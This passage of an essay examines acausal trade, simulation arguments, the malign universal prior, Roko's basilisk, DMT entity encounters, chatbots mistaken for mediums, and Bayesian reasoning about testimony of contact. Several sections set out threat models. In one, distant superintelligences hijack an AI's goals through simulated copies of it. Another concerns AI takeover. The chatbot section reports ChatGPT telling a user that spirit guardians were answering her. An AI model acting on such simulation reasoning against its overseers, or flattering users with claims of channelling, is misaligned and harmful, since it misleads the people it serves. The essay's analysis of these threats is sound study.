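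Prediction may also never end, because to simulate a partner who is simulating you, you have to simulate yourself simulating the partner, and so on. Two programs that could read each other's code might avoid this by each proving that it will cooperate if the other does. Humans don't have this kind of access to their own code or anyone else's.

### Scott Alexander's argument for something like God

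The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took acausal trade to an extreme in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay he published on April Fools' Day in 2018. His argument assumes the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every logically consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and that simpler ones in some sense exist more. In many of these universes, he argues, life arises and builds a superintelligence that takes control. These superintelligences can't reach one another, but they can calculate which others probably exist and trade with them acausally.

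Alexander expects superintelligences to merge their values, because separate bargains would be inefficient. If two AIs agreed that one had a 60% chance of winning a war between them, both might rewrite themselves to pursue a 60–40 mixture of their aims. He uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging to explain why strong superintelligences might give weak ones a larger say than their chance of winning would justify. God tosses a coin that lands heads and asks you for $5. Had it landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth $499,997.50 on average. A strong superintelligence might regard its strength as a matter of luck, like the coin landing heads.

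The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone in it, which Alexander equates with the utilitarian moral law. The merged mind could not act in our universe, but it could simulate a thousand copies of a dying person, so that most of that person carried on in its simulation. It could then treat the copies according to how the person had lived.

Readers focused on the part about copies. One asked whether a perfect replica of you on the Moon would instantly make you half as conscious. If it did, someone near Alpha Centauri could signal to Earth faster than light by creating and destroying replicas. Another replied that the argument does not require divided consciousness. If a mind is information, caring about a future copy makes about as much sense as caring about your future self.

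The argument has a weakness at an earlier step, the pact. Alexander says that joining is always better than staying out, even for selfish reasons, so every sane superintelligence would join. This is true only if the terms give each member at least what it could get elsewhere. If a superintelligence had a hundred times the average resources but only an equal say, its resources would go to everyone else's projects, and it would do better in a small pact with its peers. Counterfactual mugging gives it a reason to join only if it cares about what would have happened had it been weak. Without a universal pact, there are many coalitions with different aims, and no single will for us to obey. Even a universal pact might not match morality, because a member that wanted paperclips would count as much as one that wanted people to be happy.

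Alexander adds that the merged mind would ask only that we be good, so a decent person who accepted the whole argument would have little reason to behave differently.

### A million copies of one AI

Yudkowsky described a less benign possibility in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. (Arbital was a website for explanations of technical subjects.) Here the distant mind profits from our machines' reasoning without offering anything in return:

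1. People build an AI that cares about the causes of what it senses. For example, it works out who is typing its instructions and tries to do what those programmers really want.
2. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of this AI, all with the same experiences.
3. The AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies. By the counting used in the simulation argument, if there are a million copies and one original, it should be 99.9999% confident that it is a copy.
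4. Behind a copy's keystrokes is whatever the superintelligence has put there. The AI therefore concludes that its "programmers" probably want what the superintelligence has decided they want.
5. The original reasons in the same way, and puts our part of the universe to the use that the superintelligence prefers.

The scheme could be worthwhile for the distant superintelligence because simulating a young AI would take very few resources compared with everything the original might later control. The superintelligence never interacts with the original. As the Arbital article points out, the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would even prefer not to run the copies, as long as the AI still expected them.

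The article gives three conditions for this to work. The AI must reason about what causes its experiences, including the possibility that it is inside a simulation. It must expect distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens here. And a change in its beliefs about its surroundings must be able to redirect its goals. Rolf Nelson had proposed a similar use of simulations in 2007, but his aim was to let a well-behaved AI restrain a hostile one.

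Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article about copies, thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering a scenario that humans can imagine. He saw an AI's extreme confidence that it was being simulated as a failure to learn, since an AI that had wrongly predicted this a hundred times should notice. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might not be a mistake if the distant superintelligence really was running the copies.

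Yudkowsky has a point, because a copy whose simulators leave it alone until one decisive moment sees exactly what the original sees until then. Uneventful years are evidence against simulators who interfere often, but they are little evidence about simulators who are waiting.

Matolcsi (2024) turned the mechanism into an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humans ever control superintelligent AI and a large part of the universe, they should simulate young AIs that have just seized power. Any AI that spared its simulated humans would receive ten real planets. An AI that had seized power in the real world would lose the use of one planet by sparing us. If s is the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation, sparing us increases the number of planets it can expect to have when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about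 9%).

The AI researcher Nate Soares doubts that the probability is anywhere near that high, because humanity's success or failure may already be almost certain. If success would require 75 quantum events with even odds to all go our way, the worlds in which we succeed have about 3 parts in 10²³ of the weight. Even if the survivors there gave up all their matter, they would struggle to secure a single star for the worlds in which we fail. Matolcsi replies that the relevant starting point could be 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled, but neither of them can measure the probability.

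### Minds inside a predictor's hypotheses

In 2016 Christiano argued that minds elsewhere could steer even an ideal predictor. Such a predictor uses the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, which is a rule for predicting any sequence of data. The rule gives every program that could have printed the data so far a weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. To predict what follows 0101, you add up the weights of the programs that print 01010 and compare the total with that for 01011. No computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a model of perfect reasoning with a preference for simple explanations.

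Some very short programs generate whole universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few rules, takes only a few bytes to specify and can produce elaborate patterns. Mark Xu guesses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that a program of about 16 bytes could contain such rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and an instruction to read one cell as output, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes plausible.

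The inhabitants might spread through their universe and discover that its physics is simple. They would then know that events at certain easily described places contribute to the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They could simulate worlds where somebody uses it for an important decision, and write at those places the same data that the user is observing. As long as they predicted correctly, their program would gain weight as programs that made mistakes dropped out. When the decision came, they would write something false that suited their own aims.

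The inhabitants of the simple universe compete mainly with an honest program that simulates our universe and points to one sensor on one planet. Christiano thinks this pointing takes a lot of bits. The inhabitants can save bits by ignoring data that doesn't affect anything important, and by targeting only versions of the prior in which their own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that the choice of version gives them a factor of a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits, and that the focus on important decisions gives them another factor of a thousand, or 10 bits. Nobody knows the length of either program to within 40 bits, so we can't tell which would have more weight in the prior.

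*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants can't know where to write, because the output never feeds back into their world. It describes a small machine with 80 output instructions, each with three settings, which allows about 10³⁸ combinations that look equally likely from inside. Christiano answers that a rule that happens to read one particular camera on Earth is also extremely rare, so the inhabitants would only need to do better than a camera that nobody had built for the purpose. They could write in many places at once, for instance in the highest-energy events in their universe or in clumps of matter the size of stars.

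The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is uncomputable, so minds inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They could target only people who use an approximation, and the argument would also have to hold for that approximation. A reviewer of Xu's essay thinks it would hold for any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and builds its theories around its own observations, because such an AI would want to explain why it is itself and not something else.

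Cole Wyeth (2025) was partly persuaded of this in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The ideal predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world, so it gives its own position a low probability, and simulators who care about decision-makers would explain that position. But Wyeth adds that the other universe would have to be simple and evolve life fairly early, and that its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and would have to care a great deal about universes they will never see. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

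Matolcsi offers a remedy in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, which replaces the prior with an oracle that believes it is probably in a simulation. He thinks we should ask such an oracle for probability multiplied by stakes, rather than probability alone. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations of a decision for every real case, but the real case affects a million times as much as each simulation. The real case then matters 1,000 times more than all the simulations combined, so we should mostly act as if we were in it. This works for people who care about the total effect of their choices, but Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for someone who cares only about what happens to themselves.

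### Whether any of it applies to us

The arguments mostly concern machines that can predict one another well. Humans can't predict a superintelligence in anything like the detail that trade requires. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the other player matches your choice only half the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 points and defecting 3. A superintelligence might predict us perfectly and still have no reason to deal with us. If we can't tell what it has decided, we will act the same way whatever it decides, so it gains nothing by taking our interests into account. A rough idea of what such minds want, which a defender might say is all we need, supports at most a general policy, such as being cooperative, and not a particular instruction.

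The distant mind would also have to single us out. Xu estimates that it takes at least a megabyte to describe the circumstances of one important decision made with the universal prior. A mind with enough computing power might simulate whole universes and find us there, though we have no idea whether any mind has that much. It would be easier to adopt a policy towards civilisations of our general type. We might then benefit or suffer as members of that type, though the policy would not be aimed at us in particular.

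Rival minds might want opposite things from us, so their influence could cancel out. Xu suggests that one very simple universe might dominate the rest, because a universe's weight falls so steeply with the length of its description. Alternatively, a hundred equally influential universes might each act with a probability of 1%, so that they would rarely conflict. Both answers could help a mind that could calculate who the rivals were. We can't, so for us a demand to do something remains about as likely as a demand not to do it.

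If causal decision theory is right, acausal trade between separate agents fails. But the Arbital argument still works if only the AI on Earth follows that theory. Once the AI believes it is probably in a simulation, trying to please the simulators is an ordinary attempt to cause something. The distant superintelligence must reject causal decision theory, because running the copies causes nothing in our part of the universe.

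### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Others named the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical monster that kills with a glance. The threat is acausal because the machine does not exist yet and can't send anybody a warning. It can work only through people's expectations of what the machine will do. Punishing people once the machine exists can't bring its creation forward, so for the threat to work, people would have to expect the machine to carry it out after it had stopped being useful.

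The usual answer is a policy of never giving in. Suppose a threatener gains g if the target gives in, loses c by punishing a target who refuses, and expects the target to give in with probability y. Threatening is worthwhile only if yg is greater than (1 − y)c. Against someone who never gives in, y is zero, and a threatener who has to carry out the threat can only lose. The policy has to be firm, because if g is 100 times c, even a 1% chance that the target will give in makes the threat worthwhile.

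Thinking about such a threat would not reward a threatener unless the person was also willing to obey it. This applies even to one reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, who feared having already thought about such threats in too much detail.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay applied the same policy to hostile simulators, who would have no reason to manipulate an agent that ignored them. Another objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose a policy, and that a planted belief would seem to the agent like any other fact about the world. That is a serious problem for an AI whose predictions have gone wrong, but a person who knows they reached a threat by speculating can decline to act on it. Threats that someone delivers raise further questions, because there is a message and a sender to examine.

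### Why this is not contact

Contact requires information to cross a channel. In acausal trade, no information does, however well the two sides predict each other. We would make the same choice if the distant mind did not exist, as long as our reasoning about it stayed the same. The one complication is that we might be among the simulated copies somebody is running. Our simulator would then have a channel to us, but working out that a simulator might exist is not the same as receiving a message from one.

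Suppose that someone studies acausal trade for months and begins to "hear" a partner, who has a name, proposes terms and answers questions. The replies come from the person's own mental model of the partner and would occur whether or not the partner existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the replies should not change the odds that the partner exists. If several people report the same partner, the similarity may come from having read the same essays.

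The theory of acausal trade implies that the partner can't tell a person anything they could not have worked out alone. You can imagine asking a distant mathematician for the millionth digit of π, but unless you calculate it yourself, the answer you imagine will be a guess. If the partner supplied a fact that the person had no way of knowing, that would be evidence of an ordinary leak, a lucky guess or a real channel, and the claim that the contact was acausal would be false.

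## Reports of contact in visions, drug states and chatbot conversations

People who claim contact with a greater mind usually say that they met it, rather than that they deduced its existence or found it with a radio telescope. Researchers have studied such encounters most closely among users of N,N-dimethyltryptamine (DMT), a psychedelic drug that occurs naturally in plants and animals and is the main active ingredient of ayahuasca, a brew that Amazonian peoples drink in rituals. When inhaled, DMT usually acts for only a few minutes, but many users are left convinced that they were with somebody.

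### What DMT users report

The largest survey of these encounters came from Johns Hopkins University. Davis, Clifton and colleagues (2020), in *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine*, asked 2,561 people about their most memorable meeting with a seemingly independent being after inhaling the drug. Online advertisements had drawn more than 10,000 people, according to Merry Jane's *Thousands of DMT users report positive encounters with spirit entities, study finds*, and the researchers turned away those who did not meet their criteria, including people with diagnosed psychiatric disorders. The respondents were 32 years old on average, and 77% were men. The paper's abstract and press accounts by PsyPost's *Reports of positive encounters with autonomous entities after taking DMT suggest drug* (2020), Big Think and Merry Jane give these figures:

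| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The encounter felt more real than reality while it lasted | 81% | Big Think |
| They communicated with the being | 80% | Merry Jane |
| It changed their conception of reality | 80% | PsyPost |
| The being continued to exist afterwards | 72% | PsyPost |
| They received a message | 69% | Davis and colleagues |
| They felt fear | 41% | Davis and colleagues |
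| They received a prediction about the future | 19% | Davis and colleagues |
| The being existed wholly within themselves | 9% | PsyPost |

Merry Jane reports that nearly two-thirds found the encounter more real than reality, though that figure may be the share who still thought so later. More than half of those who had been atheists no longer called themselves atheists.

These figures show how people interpret the experience. Only the predictions could be checked against later events, and that would require a record of them made before the events, which a survey of memories can't provide.

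The respondents also chose whether to take part. VICE was one of the websites that shared the survey, and someone who had met a loving guide had more reason to fill it in than someone whose experience had been dull or awful. Davis and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the drug's harms for this reason. They surveyed only people who had met a being, so we can't use their results to estimate how often such meetings happen.

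Michael, Luke and Robinson (2021), in *An Encounter With the Other*, tried to avoid the problem of memory. They visited experienced users at home, watched them take the drug and interviewed them as soon as it wore off, usually for at least half an hour. The interviewers encouraged people to describe what they had perceived in their own words before using a label such as "alien". The paper analyses 36 interviews with 30 people, four of whom took part more than once. In 34 of the interviews (94%), the person reported meeting beings that seemed separate from themselves.

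That percentage is so high partly because of who took part. Michael and colleagues recruited through social media and word of mouth, required at least one earlier "breakthrough" (a very intense, immersive experience), and analysed only sessions strong enough to produce another. By comparison, *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* found beings in 45.5% of 3,778 accounts posted on Reddit. Michael and colleagues also excluded anyone whose past psychedelic experiences had put people at risk or done lasting psychological harm, a sensible precaution that may help explain why only three interviews described fearsome or menacing beings.

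In the home study, five people reported guidance from the beings about loving themselves or others, three reported being told to let go of suffering, and two reported warnings. Five described existence as some kind of game, and three of those accounts were remarkably alike. A person could have produced any of these messages alone.

The evidence that the beings are superintelligent is weaker still. In seven interviews, people described them as hyper-intelligent, but this was an impression. One man thought they had to be advanced because they looked so different from life on this planet. Looking unfamiliar is not evidence of intelligence, since a jellyfish would also look strange to anyone who had never seen one.

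### The case that the beings are real

*Traces of the Other – Are DMT Entities Real?*, a 2026 preprint by the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and N. Hermansson, presents the most developed argument that some of these beings exist outside the user's mind. Its abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *The Mathematical Architecture of Altered Consciousness*, presents the beings' existence as a hypothesis to test.

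The preprint starts from Hoffman's theory of conscious realism, in which reality consists of interacting conscious agents, and space, time and matter are how those agents appear to us. Hoffman compares our senses to a computer desktop, whose icons help us use the machine without resembling its circuits. In his view, evolution gave us an interface that shows only the few agents that mattered to our ancestors' survival.

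Two further ideas connect this to DMT. The first is an "experience space", the set of all possible experiences, of which ordinary life occupies a small region. The second is a "qualia kernel", a set of rules for how one experience leads to the next, which can be pictured as a table of probabilities. Suppose a mind can experience only red or green, and red follows red 90% of the time. If an agent it can't perceive begins to act on the mind, that figure might fall to 60%. This change in the pattern of experiences is what the preprint calls a trace. Gallimore and Hoffman propose that DMT pushes people into a region of the experience space with different rules, where agents they normally can't perceive leave traces strong enough to appear as beings and worlds.

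A drug acting on the brain would also change the pattern, so either an agent or a molecule could have caused a fall from 90% to 60%. To tell which, somebody would have to go beyond the mathematics and show by experiment that the pattern depends on a fact outside the person's head.

The underlying theory is also unfinished. In Nautilus' *Turning the Psychedelic Experience into a Math Problem* (2026), Hoffman says that he and his colleagues still have to derive curved spacetime and quantum field theory from it, among other things. They have eight or nine mathematical conjectures left to prove, and he says that if they can't, they are wrong.

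Hoffman uses an Australian jewel beetle to show how poorly perception tracks the truth. The males look for something brown, glossy and dimpled to mate with, and they try to mate with beer bottles that fit the description. The example works at least as well against the preprint's hypothesis, because the beetle perceives a mate where there is only glass. A sceptic thinks people on DMT make roughly the same mistake when they seem to meet a hidden agent.

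Gallimore argues that hallucination explains too little. The brain evolved to model the ordinary world, and he finds it baffling that a simple molecule should make it build alien worlds with great clarity. He compares this to a five-year-old English speaker suddenly becoming fluent in an obscure African language. But a speaker of that language could confirm the child's fluency, whereas nobody can check a DMT world in the same way, so we don't know whether the brain is modelling something accurately or producing a vivid experience that doesn't correspond to anything.

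### The proposed experiments

Gallimore and his colleagues would use an extended form of the experience called DMTx, in which a controlled infusion keeps the drug's level in the brain steady. This gives trained volunteers time to carry out a task. The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes two of the tests:

- A computer in a sealed room picks blue or yellow at random and displays it. A volunteer elsewhere tries to learn the colour from a being.
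- Two isolated volunteers take the drug, and one tries to pass a random word to the other through a being they both meet.

In the first test, someone who is only guessing will get at least 15 of the 20 colours right about 2% of the time, and all 20 about once in a million attempts. Rodriguez (2006) had earlier proposed experiments to distinguish between a hallucination, a consistent inner world and a world that exists independently. One of them asks the beings to factor a large number.

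Nobody has reported results from these tests. In June 2026 the preprint was still awaiting peer review and the experiments were only planned.

According to The Debrief, the tests should come out negative if no outside agents are involved. The Trace Institute's project page, *Traces of the Other*, goes further and says that the predictions could falsify the hypothesis. This claim is too strong because nobody can guarantee that a being will cooperate, as the preprint acknowledges. Suppose that real beings would cooperate well enough to produce a clear success in one study out of ten. A failed study would then be 90% probable if the beings are real and, ignoring flukes, certain if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so one failure would lower the odds that the beings are real by only 10%. Ten independent failures would lower them to about a third of their original value.

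A success would be much more informative, although researchers would first suspect a leak in the sealed room or a fault in the random choice. If other laboratories repeated the result and ruled those out, it would establish that information had reached the volunteer by an unknown route, but not that a being had carried it. Two volunteers who shared a word might have a direct link to each other and have imagined the messenger. Reading a colour off a screen also takes little intelligence, so even a real messenger might be no cleverer than we are.

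### How a brain could produce a stranger

The main rival account comes from neuroscience. *Computational spirits* (Mago, Deane and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. On this account, the brain determines two things about anything it perceives.

One question about these reports is whether a mind is behind the experience. People tend to infer a mind when an experience is full of new meaning and hard to explain in simpler terms. Speech, unlike random noise, gives that impression.

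The other question is whether the person reporting contact is its source. When you speak, your brain sends a copy of the command to the areas that handle hearing, which reduce their response to the expected sound. If this damping fails, something you produced can seem to come from outside. Some researchers think the voices people hear in psychosis are inner speech that the brain has failed to recognise as its own.

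DMT could bias both judgements in the same direction. Recordings show that it makes brain activity more varied and disrupts the networks that handle abstract thought, including thoughts about oneself. Mago and colleagues argue that this loosens the brain's general expectations, so that more surprising and meaningful material gets through while the usual damping weakens. The brain then has rich, apparently purposeful material that it does not recognise as its own, and it infers that someone else is there, whose appearance it draws from memory and culture.

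This model is conceptual and has no equations to predict when a being should appear. Mago and colleagues decline to say whether the beings exist. They are right not to claim more, because seeing your neighbour also involves a brain mechanism, and describing it would not show that your neighbour doesn't exist. *Philosophical Encounters with Plant Spirits and DMT Entities*, a review of a book on psychedelic philosophy, likewise criticises the habit of "explaining away" such encounters. But if a brain mechanism can produce the experience without a visitor, we have an ordinary explanation that doesn't require one.

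Some observations fit this account well. Sanders, Millière and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT*, gave the drug to 23 volunteers in a brain scanner and then interviewed them about the experience moment by moment. Presences featured in 17 interviews. In the 21 cases with a complete timeline, no presence appeared before the person had bodily effects, effects in at least one other sense, and an impression of three-dimensional space, although all of these could arrive together. So the experience seems to build up from simple parts to complex ones. Gallimore could answer that we would expect the same order if people were entering a real place and then meeting its inhabitants.

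He would have more trouble with the details. One volunteer was kicking rocks while dancing in the vision, and had actually kicked the laboratory equipment. The same person began thinking about kangaroos and then saw their outlines start to form. In both cases, ordinary sensations and thoughts became part of the vision. This does not prove that everything in it had the same source, but it makes the vividness of the rest much less impressive.

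### Whether similar reports separate the two accounts

Believers often point out that strangers describe the same beings. If people who have never met come back from an unknown place with matching stories, that suggests the place exists. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the stories match and on what else could make them match.

The reports do broadly match, with people on DMT often meeting an intelligent, friendly being that helps them or shows them things. But human brains share the receptors on which the drug acts, as well as a lifelong concern with other people. In *Fundamental Perception of Reality Altered After Using Psychedelic DMT*, Roland Griffiths, the Johns Hopkins survey's senior author, suggests that we may be wired to detect other minds because doing so kept our ancestors alive. We should therefore expect similar reports of friendly beings whether the beings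 are real or the brain produces them. The geometric patterns that many users see are easier to explain. Scientists trace them to the structure of the visual system, so the similarity doesn't require users to have visited the same place.

Users have also heard one another's stories. In DoubleBlind's opinion piece *No, DMT Aliens Aren't Real*, a psychedelics researcher argues that Terence McKenna, the writer who popularised the drug with tales of "machine elves", taught a generation what to look for. This can't be the whole explanation, because *An encounter with death* quotes a participant in a 1958 study, long before McKenna's influence, who described meeting two "quiet, sunlit Gods". Mago and colleagues add that many people are surprised by their first encounter. Still, the 1958 participant would have heard of gods, and people can be surprised by a being whose features come from things they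 already knew.

The reports differ considerably in their details. The Reddit study classed 24% of the encounters as involving a feminine being, 17% a deity, 16% an alien, 9% a creature such as a reptile or insect, 8.4% a mythological being, including the famous machine elves, and 6.5% a jester. Davis told Refractor that many of his respondents had described experiences very unlike those in the psychiatrist Rick Strassman's well-known DMT study of the 1990s. *New Report Reveals Consensus Around Benevolent Entity Encounters on DMT*, in Lucid News, instead presents agreement among respondents as the same survey's main finding. Both descriptions are fair, because respondents agreed about the beings' character even though they described different kinds of being.

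A believer can explain differences between reports by saying that the other world has many kinds of inhabitant, or that each person's interface represents the same agent differently. Either might be true, but then neither agreement nor disagreement between reports could count against the beings' existence, so similarity is much weaker evidence for it. Broad similarity is about as likely if the beings don't exist as if they do, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

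Agreement on something arbitrary would be harder to explain. Suppose that twenty people who had never heard of one another's visions each drew the same unfamiliar 30-character inscription from a wall in the DMT world. Neither shared receptors nor a common interest in friendly strangers would explain the match. Researchers could look for such a match without any help from the beings, if they collected the drawings before the participants talked to one another.

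### The argument from religious experience

Philosophers of religion had discussed much of the question of whether to trust such experiences before anyone surveyed DMT users. The best-known defence of trusting them is Richard Swinburne's principle of credulity, from his 1979 book *The Existence of God*. Swinburne argues that if something seems to you to be present, it probably is, unless you have a particular reason to doubt it. We have to start from some such rule, because we can check one perception only by relying on others. Under this principle, if it seems to someone that God is present, anyone who doubts it has to give a reason.

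One of Swinburne's reasons for rejecting the presumption in a particular case is that the experience happened in conditions known to make people's perceptions unreliable, such as under LSD. DMT reports seem to fail on this ground, since a person who mistakes laboratory equipment for rocks is not perceiving reliably. A defender could reply that the drug makes people unreliable about this world but might still show them another one accurately. That is possible, but we would have no record of success by which to judge their reports.

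Visions without drugs pass this test more often, although the distinction between them and drug-induced visions is less sharp than it looks. *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"* compared drug-free encounters with drug-induced ones, and its respondents included both DMT and ayahuasca users. These two groups answered most of the 76 questions about their encounters similarly. But ayahuasca users, who often drink the brew in organised religious groups, were more likely to say that what they met could be petitioned and that it continued to exist. The groups also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the setting shapes what people believe about the being.

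William Alston defended religious experience differently in *Perceiving God* (1991). He pointed out that nobody can prove the senses are reliable without using them. We trust them because they belong to an established practice with its own ways of catching mistakes, and Alston argued that Christian mystical experience also belongs to such a practice. A Christian who thinks that God has spoken can compare the message with scripture and the judgement of the church, and see whether the experience makes them a better person. Alston thought it was a double standard to demand independent proof from the mystic but not from someone looking at a tree.

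Other traditions have practices of the same kind but reach different conclusions. Christians report meeting a personal God, while some Hindus report experiencing a single consciousness that is all there is. Amazonian shamans report meeting plant spirits, and they too have teachers, rules and ways of recognising a deceptive spirit. If five traditions make incompatible claims about what lies behind these experiences, at most one of them is right. If their experiences are equally common and equally convincing, such experiences lead to the truth on that point at most one time in five. Eyesight doesn't have this problem, because people from all five traditions will agree about where a tree is.

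Alston accepted that this difficulty was serious and that it weakens the support experience gives to any one religion. He thought believers could still reasonably stay with the practice they knew, since they had no neutral test for choosing between practices. That may be good advice about how to live, but it helps a civilisation much less, because a civilisation contains all five groups and has to decide which, if any, to believe.

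Swinburne answered by relying only on what the experiences have in common. Perhaps everyone has met the same being and described it in the terms of their own culture. But once we remove everything on which the traditions disagree, we have little more than a strong impression that another mind was present, and Mago and colleagues think a brain can produce that impression without a visitor.

Training can also bring about experiences of contact. Mago and colleagues cite research on evangelical Christians who learned through practice to hear God's voice aloud. The training would work whether it taught them to listen to God or to hallucinate, so its success does not favour either explanation.

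### Chatbots taken for mediums

Since 2025 some people have reported contact with an outside intelligence through a chatbot. This is a new version of an old practice, in which the chatbot replaces the medium or the Ouija board.

Kashmir Hill (2025) documented one case for the New York Times in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*. A 29-year-old mother who felt lonely in her marriage asked ChatGPT whether it could channel messages from a higher plane. It replied that guardians were present and responding. She began spending hours a day talking to what she took to be non-physical beings, and came to see one, called Kael, as her true partner. She had a master's degree in social work and told Hill she was not mentally ill. When her husband confronted her about the chatbot, they fought, and the police arrested her on a charge of domestic assault.

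How the chatbot works explains most of this. Its developers train it to continue text plausibly and then adjust it towards replies that people rate highly. Much human writing describes spirits answering when called, so a question about channelling invites a reply in that style. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' approval. But the woman had started in March, before that update came out, so it can't have set her off.

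Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate covers all psychosis and mania, without separating out people who believe that a spirit is speaking. It also does not show that the chatbot caused their condition, since people who are already ill use chatbots too.

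These conversations are even weaker evidence of contact than a DMT vision, because engineers can rerun a chatbot but not a brain. If they reused the same model, the same conversation and the random numbers that helped to select each word, they should get the same reply, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. Kael would then not be needed to explain the reply. A believer could answer that the being chooses the random numbers, much as a spirit is supposed to move the pointer on a Ouija board. The test would then be whether the being ever supplies a fact that neither the program nor the user already had, which is also the test for an imagined partner in acausal trade.

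## How far a report of contact should change what we believe

Few people will ever meet a being in a vision or find a strange signal in telescope data. The rest of us have to decide how much to believe those who say they have. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem, how much to believe reports of miracles, since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's maxim

The classic argument comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He defined a miracle as a breach of a law of nature by God or some other invisible agent, and reasoned as follows:

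1. A wise person believes things in proportion to the evidence.
2. The evidence for a law of nature is uniform experience, and experience can't supply anything stronger.
3. Our trust in witnesses also rests on experience, which tells us that they sometimes lie or make mistakes.
4. When someone reports a miracle, we should therefore ask which would be the greater miracle, that the report is false or that the event happened, and reject the greater one.

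Hume argued that we should believe a witness to a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony "would be more miraculous, than the event which he relates". He then said that even this conceded too much, because no miracle in history had enough witnesses of such good sense, education and integrity that we could rule out delusion and deceit.

Hume's argument was narrower than people often suppose. As the philosopher Keith Parsons points out, Hume allowed that testimony might establish an event contrary to the usual course of nature, and denied only that it could establish one firmly enough to found a religion. His example was eight days of darkness over the whole Earth. He thought we should believe it had happened if writers in every language recorded it and travellers from every country brought back the same account.

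A radio message from another star would break no law of nature, so in Hume's terms it would be a marvel, not a miracle. A simulator who suspended the laws of physics to speak to us would be much closer to his idea of a miracle, and so would a voice in a vision that dictates how everyone should live.

One of critics' two complaints about the argument is that the maxim says very little. Millican (2013), who defends Hume, reports the charge that it is "correct but unhelpful", because it amounts to saying that testimony doesn't establish a miracle unless it makes the miracle more likely than not.

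The other complaint concerns Hume's view that the evidence from testimony shrinks "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual", as Langtry quotes him in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*. The philosopher Victor Reppert imagines his local newspaper reporting that he has won the lottery. His chance of winning was far smaller than the share of the paper's reports that are wrong, so Hume's theory, taken literally, implies that we should disbelieve the report, and clearly we shouldn't.

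Some invented numbers show why. Say there are ten million tickets, one for each player, and the paper names the wrong winner once in a thousand draws. If Reppert lost, the paper would have to make a mistake and pick his name out of ten million, which has a probability of about one in ten billion. If he won, the paper would almost certainly name him. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion. Multiplying the prior odds of one to ten million by this ratio gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that he won.

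Reports of contact seldom have this advantage. A newspaper that names the wrong lottery winner could print any of ten million names, but hoaxers, dreamers and misled observers tend to tell the same few stories, and one of them is that a powerful being has a message for humanity.

### Earman's witnesses

In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993), the philosopher of science John Earman examined attempts to put Hume's argument into Bayesian form. He was harsher on Hume in a 2000 book. The paper *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* quotes his verdict that Hume's principles, once spelled out, are "either vapid, specious, or at variance with actual scientific practice".

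His most important objection concerns numbers of witnesses. Suppose each witness is r times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't, and that their errors are independent. Then Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by r once for each of n witnesses:

posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

If the odds of a contact start at 1 to a million and r is 99, one witness raises them to about 1 to 10,000. Three make them roughly even, and a fourth makes them 96 to 1 in favour. Poor witnesses can also be enough if there are many of them. If r is only 2, twenty witnesses bring the odds to about even. However low the prior, as long as it is above zero, enough independent witnesses will overcome it, a point the mathematician Charles Babbage made against Hume in the 1830s.

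This is a theorem, so it holds even if contact is very improbable. A sceptic has to argue that the witnesses are not independent, and in reports of contact they usually are not.

### Why the witnesses are seldom independent

Independence here means that if the event did not happen, one person's false report does not make another's more likely. Reports can fail this condition even if the witnesses did not plot together. If a strange light fools one person on a beach, it will probably fool the next person too.

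Suppose each witness would always report a real contact, and when there was none, would have a 1% chance of reporting one through an error of their own. Suppose also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared cause, such as a hoax or a misleading light, would make all of them report contact.

| Witnesses who agree | Likelihood ratio with independent errors | Likelihood ratio with the shared cause |
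|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 1,000 |

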